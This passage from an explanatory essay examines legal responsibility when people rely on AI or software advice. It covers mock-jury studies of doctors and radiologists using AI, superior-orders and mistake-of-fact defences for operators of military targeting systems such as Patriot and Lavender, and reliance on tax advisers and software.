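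These four versions correspond to the four injury scenarios in the Oldrug and Newdrug hypothetical. Tacconelli and colleagues later presented the same case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts and do not use lay juries.

| Software recommended | Doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
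|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard (accepts) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard (accepts) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard (rejects) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard (rejects) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the second score for German physicians as 60.07, an obvious slip for 6.07.)

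Price and colleagues read malpractice law as putting a doctor who follows software to a nonstandard treatment at greater risk of liability than one who rejects such advice and gives standard care. The 2020 participants judged the first doctor more favorably, by 5.09 to 4.55. They also favored standard treatment, but agreement with the software counted for nearly twice as much. Following the software added 1.22 points whether the dose was standard or not, while giving the standard dose added 0.68 when agreement with the software was held constant.

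Tobia and colleagues considered whether this average might combine two groups, one that cared only about the software and another that cared only about standard care. The ratings had a single peak, which makes that unlikely, and 77 percent of participants rated the importance of both factors at or above the midpoint.

The American replication produced the same ranking with much smaller differences. Following the software added 0.42 points, and giving the standard dose added 0.29. A doctor who accepted nonstandard advice no longer scored significantly higher than one who rejected it. Tacconelli and colleagues call those two ratings equivalent, but their test ruled out only a difference of half a standard deviation or more. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, but differences between the two online samples could also explain some of the change. Neither sample can show what people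 think of 2026 software.

German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople and rated accepting nonstandard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. If court-appointed experts think the same way, a German doctor runs little legal risk by following nonstandard advice. But these physicians all came from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience of testifying in court.

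### Missed findings and disclosed error rates

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues came closer to measuring how many jurors would find a doctor liable, which an average rating of 5.09 doesn't show. In their experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 American adults answered yes or no to one question, quoted in 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)*: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Of these participants, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who missed a lung cancer. Each participant saw one of five versions of the case. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentages who sided with the patient.

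| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Mock jurors judged a radiologist who made the same mistake as the software about as favorably as one who had no software. The small differences in the table were not statistically significant. They judged a radiologist who dismissed a correct flag much more harshly. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and says he suspects people think of AI as magic.

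Some of the penalty could be sensible, however. The flag shows that the abnormality was detectable, and it gave the radiologist a reason to look again. A juror who thought the software was mediocre could still hold both points against the radiologist.

The false omission rate is the share of cleared scans that are abnormal, here 1 percent, and the false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, here 50 percent. In the brain-bleed case, disclosing either rate helped the radiologist a great deal, and the penalty for dismissing the flag disappeared. In the lung-cancer case, the improvements were only 7.1 and 5.6 points. If the researchers divided the group evenly, each version had about 136 participants, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The researchers suggest that participants may have viewed the severity of the two conditions and outcomes differently.

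They also suggest that reminding jurors that the software is imperfect makes them more forgiving of human error. This explains the effect of the 50 percent figure better than that of the 1 percent figure, which makes the software look excellent. Jurors given the 1 percent figure may instead have reasoned that if such a good system missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

It is debatable whether jurors should be so lenient after hearing that half the flags are false, since a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a real bleed. In Learned Hand's formula, *P* is 0.5, the potential loss is enormous and the burden of a second look is small. Jurors who had assumed that a flag was nearly always right were correct to revise their view of the radiologist, but the flag was still a serious warning. A patient's lawyer would presumably say so and might also cite the share of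 real bleeds that the software catches, whereas participants heard only the share of flags that are false.

### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a 2026 experiment in which Bernstein's group again used a brain-bleed case, this time with 282 participants. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The software correctly flags the brain scan, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen a bleed, and suffers irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist reads the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist reads it first without the software and then again with the flag.

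Among mock jurors told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (74.7 percent) sided with the patient. The share fell to 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) among those told of a double reading, close to the figure for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment.

Both radiologists dismissed the same flag and did the patient the same harm, so participants apparently gave the one who read the scan twice credit for the procedure. Perhaps they suspected that someone who looked only once had not taken the flag seriously. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but that doesn't fit this case, because the radiologist overrode the AI.

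The double reading also combines two changes, an extra look and an opinion formed before seeing the software's output, and the experiment can't show which mattered. A hospital would want to know, because a quick provisional opinion might take much less time than a full extra reading. Bernstein and colleagues expect double reading to improve accuracy by reducing automation bias, but they offer this as theory, and a survey of jurors could not test it.

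### Older experiments with computer aids

Researchers had asked similar questions about much simpler decision aids. In the larger of two experiments in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), Pezzo and Pezzo gave 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates cases with bad outcomes. The doctor agreed with the aid, followed it against their own opinion, defied it or did not use one. Participants found less fault with doctors who agreed with the aid or followed it than with the other two groups, whom they blamed about equally. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates but predicted the undergraduates' answers accurately, which suggests that future doctors had a fair idea of how laypeople would judge them.

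The most realistic of these experiments used a filmed trial. Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow sent DVDs to 1,000 adults eligible for jury service and received usable answers from 655. The doctor on trial had to decide whether to operate for suspected appendicitis. The film had eight versions, which differed in whether he used the Alvarado score (a points system for diagnosing appendicitis), whether the patient's symptoms would have produced a high or a low score, and whether he operated. The patient suffered the same bad outcome in every version.

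The two accounts of this trial differ on the verdicts. A conference abstract, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?* (2006), reports that jurors were more likely to find a breach when the doctor had used the score and ignored its recommendation to operate. The journal article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (2008), reports that using the aid had no influence on the verdict. The article probably deserves more weight because it is later and fuller. Both report that jurors who found a breach wanted to punish the doctor more if he had ignored the aid's recommendation.

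### How much protection agreement gives

In both experiments, mock jurors judged a doctor who agreed with the aid more favourably than one who defied it, by 22.9 percentage points in the brain-bleed case. The results differ on how jurors judged a doctor who had no aid. The Pezzos found that jurors judged the unaided doctor like the one who defied the aid, so agreeing with an aid reduced blame compared with having none. Bernstein's group found that jurors judged the unaided doctor like the one who agreed with the aid, so sharing the software's mistake made no significant difference.

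The chemotherapy experiments included no doctor who worked without AI, so they can't show whether following the software helped doctors or rejecting it hurt them. Tobia and colleagues warn against using their results to decide whether a hospital should introduce AI.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers measured blame. The Pezzos asked mock jurors to rate fault, and ratings can show small differences that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Bernstein's comparison had too few people per version to detect a modest benefit reliably, so agreeing with the software may still protect doctors a little. People may also expect more of software now than they did in 2006.

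The results on defiance are more consistent. In these experiments, doctors who defied advice that turned out to be right never fared significantly better than doctors who gave the same treatment or missed the same diagnosis by following the aid, and they usually fared worse. How much worse is uncertain. The difference was a large change in verdicts for Bernstein's radiologists, a fraction of a point for the American oncologist of 2023, and perhaps only a harsher punishment for Arkes's surgeon.

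### What a written case leaves out

According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants learned before reading the 2026 case that a radiologist must use the care that radiologists ordinarily use. They heard no expert witnesses, whose testimony about whether the flag deserved more attention could shrink or enlarge the AI penalty. Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on both chemotherapy experiments, calls the first experiment "just one piece of the complex picture of tort liability" in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*.

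Participants also answered alone. Deliberation could correct individual mistakes but also magnify differences between cases. Suppose courts drew juries of twelve at random from people like those in the double-reading experiment. Before any discussion, a majority would favour the patient in about 94 percent of juries in the single-reading case and about 47 percent in the double-reading case. If juries usually reach the verdict their initial majority favoured, a gap of 22 percentage points between individuals becomes a gap of about 47 points between juries.

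Mock jurors' knowledge of the outcome is a different kind of limitation, because real jurors have it too. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and the jurors can see it. Learning that an AI correctly flagged the abnormality may have the same effect on people who never see the scan. Telling mock jurors the outcome therefore makes the experiments more realistic forecasts of verdicts but less useful evidence of what a careful doctor would have done at the time.

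Most of these cases also give jurors only one person to blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) let 199 mock jurors divide fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system in cases about generative AI, none of which was a malpractice suit. Thirty-six percent assigned some fault to the system. When the researchers explained that it could not legally bear fault, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim in 27 to 73 percent of such responses, depending on the method of calculation. A juror who can only answer yes or no about a radiologist might similarly be giving the radiologist blame meant for the software or the hospital. But adding defendants may not help doctors much. Bettelheim describes work by Johns Hopkins researchers in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems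 or regulators.

### Errors that the experiments miss

In Bernstein's experiments, the radiologist always misses a disease that is present. In the first experiment, the radiologist either defers to software that also missed it or overrides software that flagged it. The follow-up covers only the override, so nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the software also misses a bleed.

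Neither includes false alarms. For example, the software might wrongly flag a bleed and the radiologist accept the flag, so that a stroke patient goes without t-PA and is left disabled. Or the software might correctly clear a scan, but the radiologist reports a tumour and the patient dies in unnecessary surgery. There is little evidence on mistaken overrides that lead to needless treatment, as in the second case. The nearest equivalent in the chemotherapy experiments is the doctor who rejects a standard dose and gives five times as much. That doctor was rated lowest in all four samples, but the patient did have cancer and needed treatment. Arkes's film included a surgeon who operated on a patient with few symptoms. Jurors were less likely to side with him than with one who did not operate, and the conference abstract reports harsher punishment for defying the score even when the score weighed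 against surgery.

This gap matters because a radiologist who knew only the existing results would have good reason to act on every flag. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are already too severe, and that patients suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests as a result. An experiment using a case of unnecessary surgery would help show whether jurors penalise any disagreement with the software or mainly the failure to find a disease it found.

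## Superior orders: whether an algorithm's output can excuse as a command can

Under military law, a soldier who obeys an unlawful order can sometimes escape punishment simply because it was an order, a plea known as superior orders. Malpractice law has no such plea, and a doctor who follows bad advice normally has to show that a competent colleague might have done the same. If a targeting system's output were enough like a command, an operator who followed it and killed civilians might be able to plead superior orders.

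### From Leipzig to My Lai

After the First World War, the Allies let Germany try some accused war criminals before its own Supreme Court in Leipzig. In June 1921 the court tried Karl Neumann, a submarine commander who admitted sinking the British hospital ship Dover Castle in May 1917. The German Admiralty had told its commanders that Britain was using hospital ships to move troops and munitions, and had ordered them to attack such ships under certain conditions. German military law held the superior alone responsible for a criminal order, unless the subordinate went beyond it or knew that its purpose was criminal. The court found that neither exception applied to Neumann and acquitted him. *U-Boat Commander*, a newspaper report from the time, describes a trial that lasted a few hours, in which the prosecutor defended the accused.

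The acquittal left open who should answer for the order. *The Leipzig Trials*, a dispatch from London that June, raised the question at once. *Internal Germany*, from the Australian and N.Z. Cable Association, carried a semi-official German statement that other proceedings would deal with the legality of the orders. The Leipzig court never convicted anyone at the Admiralty for those orders.

A few weeks later the same court convicted two junior officers, Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt, in the case of the Llandovery Castle, a Canadian hospital ship that a German submarine had sunk in June 1918. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, had then attacked the survivors' lifeboats. Patzig could not be found for trial. Dithmar and Boldt had helped him, and they argued in their defence that he had ordered the attack. The judges replied that even simple sailors knew it was a crime to kill defenceless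 people in lifeboats. Each man received four years in prison, and both soon escaped. History Today's *The Failure of the Leipzig War Crimes Trials* notes that many critics denounced the trials as a failure, but later courts took up the reasoning of this judgment.

The Admiralty had ordered Neumann to attack and had also made a factual claim about what hospital ships were carrying, which he could not easily check from a submarine. Dithmar and Boldt could see for themselves that the people in the boats were helpless. Targeting software provides factual claims like the Admiralty's, but usually without an order to attack.

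In 1945 the Allies barred the defence of superior orders for the major German war criminals. Under Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, an order could reduce a defendant's punishment but not remove his responsibility. Without this rule, each defendant could have blamed a superior until all responsibility rested with Hitler, who was dead.

Other courts left some room for the defence of superior orders. In the Peleus trial of 1945, a British court tried the submarine captain Heinz Eck and four of his crew over the shooting of shipwrecked sailors. According to the trial record reproduced by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Eck thought his measures were justified. His subordinates argued that they had followed his orders. The court's legal adviser accepted that no sailor can carry "a library of international law", but thought that nobody needed one to see that this order was unlawful.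 The court convicted all five men.

The best-known American case is *United States v. Calley*. A court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968. Calley said that his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the killings, which Medina denied. The judge told the jurors that obedience would excuse Calley unless he knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that this test was too strict and that obedience should excuse him unless even the least intelligent soldier would have known the order was unlawful. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973. Judge Robert Quinn thought the choice of test didn't matter, because any soldier would know it was illegal to kill infants and unarmed captives. Judge William Darden dissented, preferring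 the more lenient test because soldiers in combat have to obey at once.

### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains a narrow version of the defence. Under Article 33, a person who commits a crime under orders remains responsible unless all three of these conditions hold:

1. The person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior.
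2. The person did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Article 33 also treats every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available only for war crimes. An Israeli military court gave the classic description of manifest illegality in 1958, after border police shot villagers returning home during a curfew they had not heard about. The court compared such illegality to a black flag flying over the order, visible to anyone without a lawyer's help.

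Discipline is the traditional reason for the defence. Armies depend on quick obedience, and a unit that debates every instruction under fire may lose people. Fairness is another reason. Refusing a lawful order is a crime, so without the defence a soldier who is unsure whether an order is lawful risks prison either way. The soldier also usually knows much less than the commander about the target and the reasons for attacking it.

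The main argument against treating every order as an excuse is deterrence. If an order always excused, a commander could license any atrocity, and the people best placed to prevent it would have no legal reason to refuse. The discipline argument is also weak for the worst cases, since no army needs its soldiers to shoot captives on command. The manifest illegality test is a compromise that allows soldiers to obey when in doubt but requires them to refuse when the crime is obvious. It excuses people like Neumann, whose act was arguably criminal but not obviously so to him. Excusing them is easier to accept if the person who gave the order can still go to prison.

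### Why an output is not an order

An algorithm's output normally fails Article 33's first condition, because the operator is free to reject it and commits no offence by doing so. Most of the fairness argument also falls away, because the operator does not face punishment for refusing.

Coco suggests that soldiers may be especially reluctant to contradict a machine because armies are hierarchical and the machine has cost so much to develop. But Article 33 requires a legal obligation to obey, and this pressure does not create one. The discipline argument applies to algorithms a little better, since air-defence crews also have to act quickly. That need for speed is a reason to forgive honest mistakes made in a hurry, whether a crew relied on an algorithm or misidentified an aircraft by sight.

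A bigger difference is that an order comes from someone a court can punish. When superior orders excuses a soldier, guilt is supposed to move up to the commander, but software cannot bear guilt. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, describes how the programmers, data labellers and testers of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) all influence its output. Some of them may be at fault, but none of them chose the particular target, and each could be convicted only if they had committed a crime of their own.

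An algorithm's output, such as "Incoming missile," is a factual claim that can be true or false, but it is not lawful or unlawful in the way an order is. The order "Shoot the prisoners" is unlawful even if everything the speaker believes about the prisoners is true.

### When a commander orders reliance on the system

Article 33 can apply, however, if a commander tells operators to attack whatever the system identifies, because the operators then have a duty to obey and a superior who can be held responsible for the instruction. A court would have to decide whether the instruction itself was manifestly unlawful.

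Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in Gaza for their resemblance to known militants, show how hard this could be. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) cites press reports that Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men, that up to 10 percent of its identifications were wrong, and that military protocol let officers accept its lists with little scrutiny. One source told reporters he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military has disputed this account and says its analysts examine each target independently.

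Suppose a commander did give such an order and everyone knew the error rate. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Israel has not ratified it, but many states regard these rules as binding on everyone. A twenty-second check looks like a clear failure to verify. But a junior officer could reasonably assume that others had already checked the intelligence, and an order to move quickly through a list isn't manifestly unlawful in the way that an order to shoot captives is.

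The commander would be in a worse position. An operator who approves one name can correctly believe that the man is probably a militant, but a commander who has 100 names approved should expect about ten mistakes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 identifications are right is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 percent. The commander would therefore be practically certain that the policy would kill people who were not militants, even though no single strike was likely to. It is unclear whether near-certainty about a series of strikes could prove an intention to attack civilians in any one of them, but such near-certainty is much closer to a guilty state of mind than anything the operator knew.

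### Mistakes of fact and the Rendulic rule

Neumann knew that he was attacking a hospital ship and thought it was lawful. Article 33 of the Rome Statute covers mistakes of law like his. An operator who follows a wrong output usually makes a mistake of fact instead, such as thinking that a civilian car is a military vehicle. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means that the person lacked the state of mind the crime requires.

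For the crime of attacking civilians, the ICC requires proof that the attacker intended to target civilians, which means at least being aware that they were present. An operator lacks that awareness if the software wrongly identifies civilians as a military target and the operator honestly believes it. Coco points out that the mistake doesn't have to be reasonable, although a very unreasonable one may lead judges to suspect that the operator is lying. A mistake that makes no legal difference, such as firing at one civilian in the belief that it was another, does not excuse the operator.

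| | Superior orders (Article 33) | Mistake of fact (Article 32) |
|---|---|---|
| What the defendant got wrong | Whether the order was lawful | What the target was |
| Legal duty to obey | Required | Not required |
| Limit on the plea | Fails if the order was manifestly unlawful | Belief must be honest but need not be reasonable |
| Genocide and crimes against humanity | Never available | Available if the mistake removes the required state of mind |

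At the ICC, an operator has little reason to argue that the output was like an order, because the mistake defence in Article 32 is broader and has fewer conditions. This also applies to the crime of causing excessive civilian harm. Coco notes that under the ICC's rules the attacker must personally have judged the harm excessive, and an operator who trusted a low casualty estimate did not make that judgment.

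Other courts have been stricter. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so an operator who suspected an error and fired anyway could be guilty there. The legal scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that the ICC treat wilful blindness, a deliberate choice not to confirm a strong suspicion, as knowledge. According to Coco, no ICC case has adopted this, and even if one did, prosecutors might still be unable to prove that the operator intended to hit civilians.

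Mistakes of fact aren't always easy to separate from mistakes of law. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that outputs can change how soldiers classify people under the law of war, even when the software makes no legal classification. Her example is a system that analyses how people walk and identifies a disabled civilian as a threat. Bo mentions that regularly changing one's phone number can also contribute to being classified as a combatant. Learning how such a system works could weaken an operator's defence. An operator who knows nothing about these indicators and trusts the label has made a mistake of fact. But one who knows that the label rests on phone habits, and thinks that such habits make a person a lawful target, has made a mistake of law, which is much harder to excuse under Article 32.

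The Rendulic rule depends more on what the operator could have checked. Lothar Rendulic was a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were in close pursuit of his retreating army. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of this charge but convicted him of others. It judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time and accepted that his conclusion could be faulty without being criminal. In the modern version of the rule, a court judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time of the decision. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a similar test for civilian casualties, asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

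This rule fits algorithmic guidance well because the output is one piece of information, and a court can ask what else the operator had, whether it contradicted the output and whether there was time to look. An operator who ignored a live video of children around the target would fail the test, even if he sincerely believed the label. However, the rule developed for commanders who plan operations, so applying it to a sergeant at a console extends it. It also has the awkward side effect of giving operators a better defence when their army gives them less information.

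### The 2003 Patriot shootdown

The American Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado presents a hard case for all these tests. The shooting was not a war crime, because the crew mistakenly hit an allied military aircraft. Coco therefore asks what would have followed if the aircraft had been civilian.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the fullest account of the Patriot crew's position. Their radar showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should have answered automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The Patriot battery could have used a second, unencrypted query, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment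 was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the Patriot crew as acting on the computer's recommendation. Strictly speaking, the computer supplied only a classification, and the rules of engagement then allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The army had also trained its Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. A prediction can come close to an instruction when standing rules already set out the response.

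Even so, Article 33 would be a poor fit, because the rules permitted the crew to fire but apparently did not oblige them to. Mistake of fact fits easily, since they thought they were shooting at a missile. They would also have a strong case under the Rendulic rule, because they made the obvious check, which was of the transponder. The strongest point against them is that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed if they had waited. But they had only about a minute, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

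The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including classification criteria so broad that an ordinary descent towards an airfield could match them. The crew were fully trained, but their training covered generic threats and not how to spot false alarms. The junior defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. American investigators found no negligence by the crew, and no one faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

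It seems right that the crew went unpunished, but the army had received a warning. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, writes that the software was "brittle", meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. By his account, he was urging caution about its automatic mode by 1992, without success. In the 2003 war, two of Patriot's 11 engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. If anyone was culpable for the loss of the Tornado, it was probably someone who had decided how the army would use the system and train its crews.

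The other aircraft was an American F-18. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that people could check a target before anything fired. When radar interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that wasn't there, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired, and the pilot died. An army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The officer had given a lawful order, and neither he nor the people who carried it out decided to shoot.

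In an earlier friendly-fire case, in 1994, two F-15 pilots flew past two American helicopters over Iraq and misidentified them by eye. The air force disqualified the pilots from flying for three years, and members of a radar plane's crew faced similar punishments, according to The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*. Perhaps military authorities forgive a mistake more readily when a machine made it first. But the pilots also had a better chance than the Patriot crew to identify the aircraft correctly, and the recommended reprimand in the F-18 case is evidence against this explanation.

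### Could an output be manifestly wrong?

A limit similar to manifest illegality could apply to algorithms, so that operators could rely on an output unless it was so plainly wrong that an ordinary operator would have noticed. Operators would not be blamed for missing subtle errors, but someone who bombed a school bus because the software classified it as a tank would still be punished.

The wrongness of an order is usually visible in the order itself. An instruction to kill infants, for example, is shocking in any circumstances. But the symbol for a false missile looks exactly like the symbol for a real one, so the operator can only recognise the error from another source, such as a camera, another sensor or knowledge of the war.

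Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought there was plenty of such knowledge in 2003. "We ruled the skies in Iraq," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, so almost any aircraft there had to be American or British. The Patriot crew thought they were looking at a missile, but his point still partly applies because anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft. An expert with a map of the campaign might have found the symbol implausible, but a crew with poor communications and training on generic threats was much less likely to work this out in a minute.

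A court would therefore have to ask what was manifest to someone with the operator's training and display. This test is fair to the operator, but it lets an army lower the standard by training its people badly. Judging operators by the training they should have had would avoid this problem, but it would mean convicting them for their superiors' failures. It would be better to judge operators by the training they actually received and to treat bad training as a separate wrong by whoever was responsible for it.

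A manifest-error limit would also be too weak on its own. The reported 20-second check of Lavender's targets was in effect a test for manifest error. It would catch a woman wrongly listed as a male militant, but not a male teacher listed by the same mistake. Operators could approve every output that wasn't absurd without looking at the evidence. The Rendulic rule would catch more of these cases because it would also require operators to make reasonable use of the information available to them. The manifest-error test could then be the minimum, applying even when there is no time for anything else.

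The limit should also apply when operators override the algorithm. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Coco cites an account in which too little trust in the ship's computer was one of the causes. If operators could be punished only for wrongly following an algorithm, the law would not cover such cases and might encourage more of them.

### The dispute over accountability gaps

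If a mistake of fact excuses the operator and nobody else has committed a crime, civilians can die in an unlawful attack without anyone being criminally responsible. Scholars call this an accountability gap and disagree about whether military AI makes it worse.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whose 2023 article Bo answers, thinks critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate the gap in criminal responsibility. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argues that the gap created by machines should worry us only if it is larger than the one we already accept for human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he expects machines to identify targets more accurately.

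Bo agrees that the gap already exists but denies that we should accept it as inevitable. She also rejects comparing a machine's errors with a human's, because most armies plan to use AI together with people. We lack good statistics on human targeting errors, and a system's accuracy in tests may not carry over to a new battlefield. Calling each death a mistake can also hide a pattern and let everyone feel innocent, since the analyst can blame the commander's demands and the commander can blame the intelligence.

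Another weakness of Heller's comparison is that accuracy is a rate, so the number of mistakes can rise even as accuracy improves. If human planners attack 100 targets and get 10 percent wrong, and AI lets them attack 1,000 with 5 percent wrong, mistaken attacks rise from 10 to 50. These figures are invented, but Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that another Israeli system, Gospel, increased target production from tens a year to hundreds a day. Heller is still right about the law, because an honest mistake does not become a crime when there are many others like it.

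Bo is also concerned about blaming the wrong person. In some aviation accidents, investigators and the public still held pilots responsible after automation had taken over much of the flying. She worries that courts may do the same to operators, or treat blaming the commander as the answer to every case. By 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so there were no cases to test her concern. She expects future cases to focus more on failures to supervise and on which risks were foreseeable. For most war crimes at the ICC, that would be a change in the law.

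Scharf and Bazzy think judges can close the gap with existing doctrines. Commanders are already liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy would treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate" and count developers, procurement officers and operators among its commanders. A commander who never asked how often the system was wrong could then be guilty without intending any harm.

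The doctrine does not obviously allow this attractive result. Coco explains that, on the orthodox view, a commander is responsible only for crimes by human subordinates. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who made an honest mistake has not committed one. A programmer also lacks the authority over a military operation that makes an officer responsible for it. If judges filled these gaps by analogy, they would be convicting people for conduct that was not clearly criminal at the time.

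Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal relies on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. The court convicted him as an accessory because he knowingly contributed to a group that was going to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy would apply the same reasoning to people who knowingly rely on dangerous AI, treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". But the fighters at Bogoro meant to attack civilians, and Katanga knew it. When everyone involved believes the targets are lawful, there is no criminal purpose to contribute to. The precedent would fit much better if officers used a targeting system as cover for strikes they knew were unlawful.

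Both proposals leave out strict liability, which Scharf and Bazzy reject because people could be convicted of very serious crimes without being at fault. A new offence might be a cleaner solution. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin has proposed a crime of recklessly perpetrating an international crime, and Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence offences with lower sentences. Under a recklessness offence, the Patriot crew would probably be acquitted because they had no particular reason to doubt what they saw, but a commander who knew that one target in ten was wrong and still told operators to spend 20 seconds on each could be convicted.

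## Reasonable reliance on advisers, records and software

At the International Criminal Court, an honest mistake about a target can save a soldier from conviction even if the mistake was careless. Civilian law is usually stricter. It excuses taxpayers, company directors and police officers for some mistakes that came from a source they trusted, but only if the trust was reasonable. The rules for each group developed separately but have largely the same requirements, and some of the rulings already concern software.

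### Professional advice on tax

American taxpayers who underpay through negligence owe a penalty of 20 percent of the underpayment. They can avoid it by proving "reasonable cause" and good faith, for example by showing that a professional gave them bad advice.

Courts take the test for such advice from the U.S. Tax Court's *Neonatology Assocs., P.A. v. Comm'r*, decided in 2000. Several doctors had their practices pay for what looked like group life insurance and deduct the payments. In one case the practice paid $9,906 for a year's cover that cost about $1,690, and the rest went into a credit that the doctor expected to get back later. The court disallowed the excess deductions. To escape the penalty as well, each taxpayer had to prove three things:

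1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify reliance.
2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

The doctors proved none of them. They had relied on an insurance agent who had no tax expertise and, as most of them knew, stood to profit from the sale. Relying on a real specialist can change the outcome. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a blog on tax litigation, reports that the Tax Court recently excused taxpayers who had relied on alliantgroup, a large firm that advises on research credits.

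In *Boyle* (1985), the Supreme Court held that relying on a lawyer to meet the deadline did not excuse a taxpayer's late return. A taxpayer may need an expert to judge whether the law requires a return, but not to look up the date it is due. The same distinction would be useful for operators, who have a better claim to rely on software for what they can't judge themselves than for what they could see by looking.

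An excused taxpayer still owes the tax. The excuse removes the punishment and leaves the underlying debt alone.

### Taxpayers who blamed their software

In *Bunney* (2000), a dispute over retirement accounts after a divorce, the Tax Court remarked that tax software can be no better than the information its user enters, and judges have repeated the remark since.

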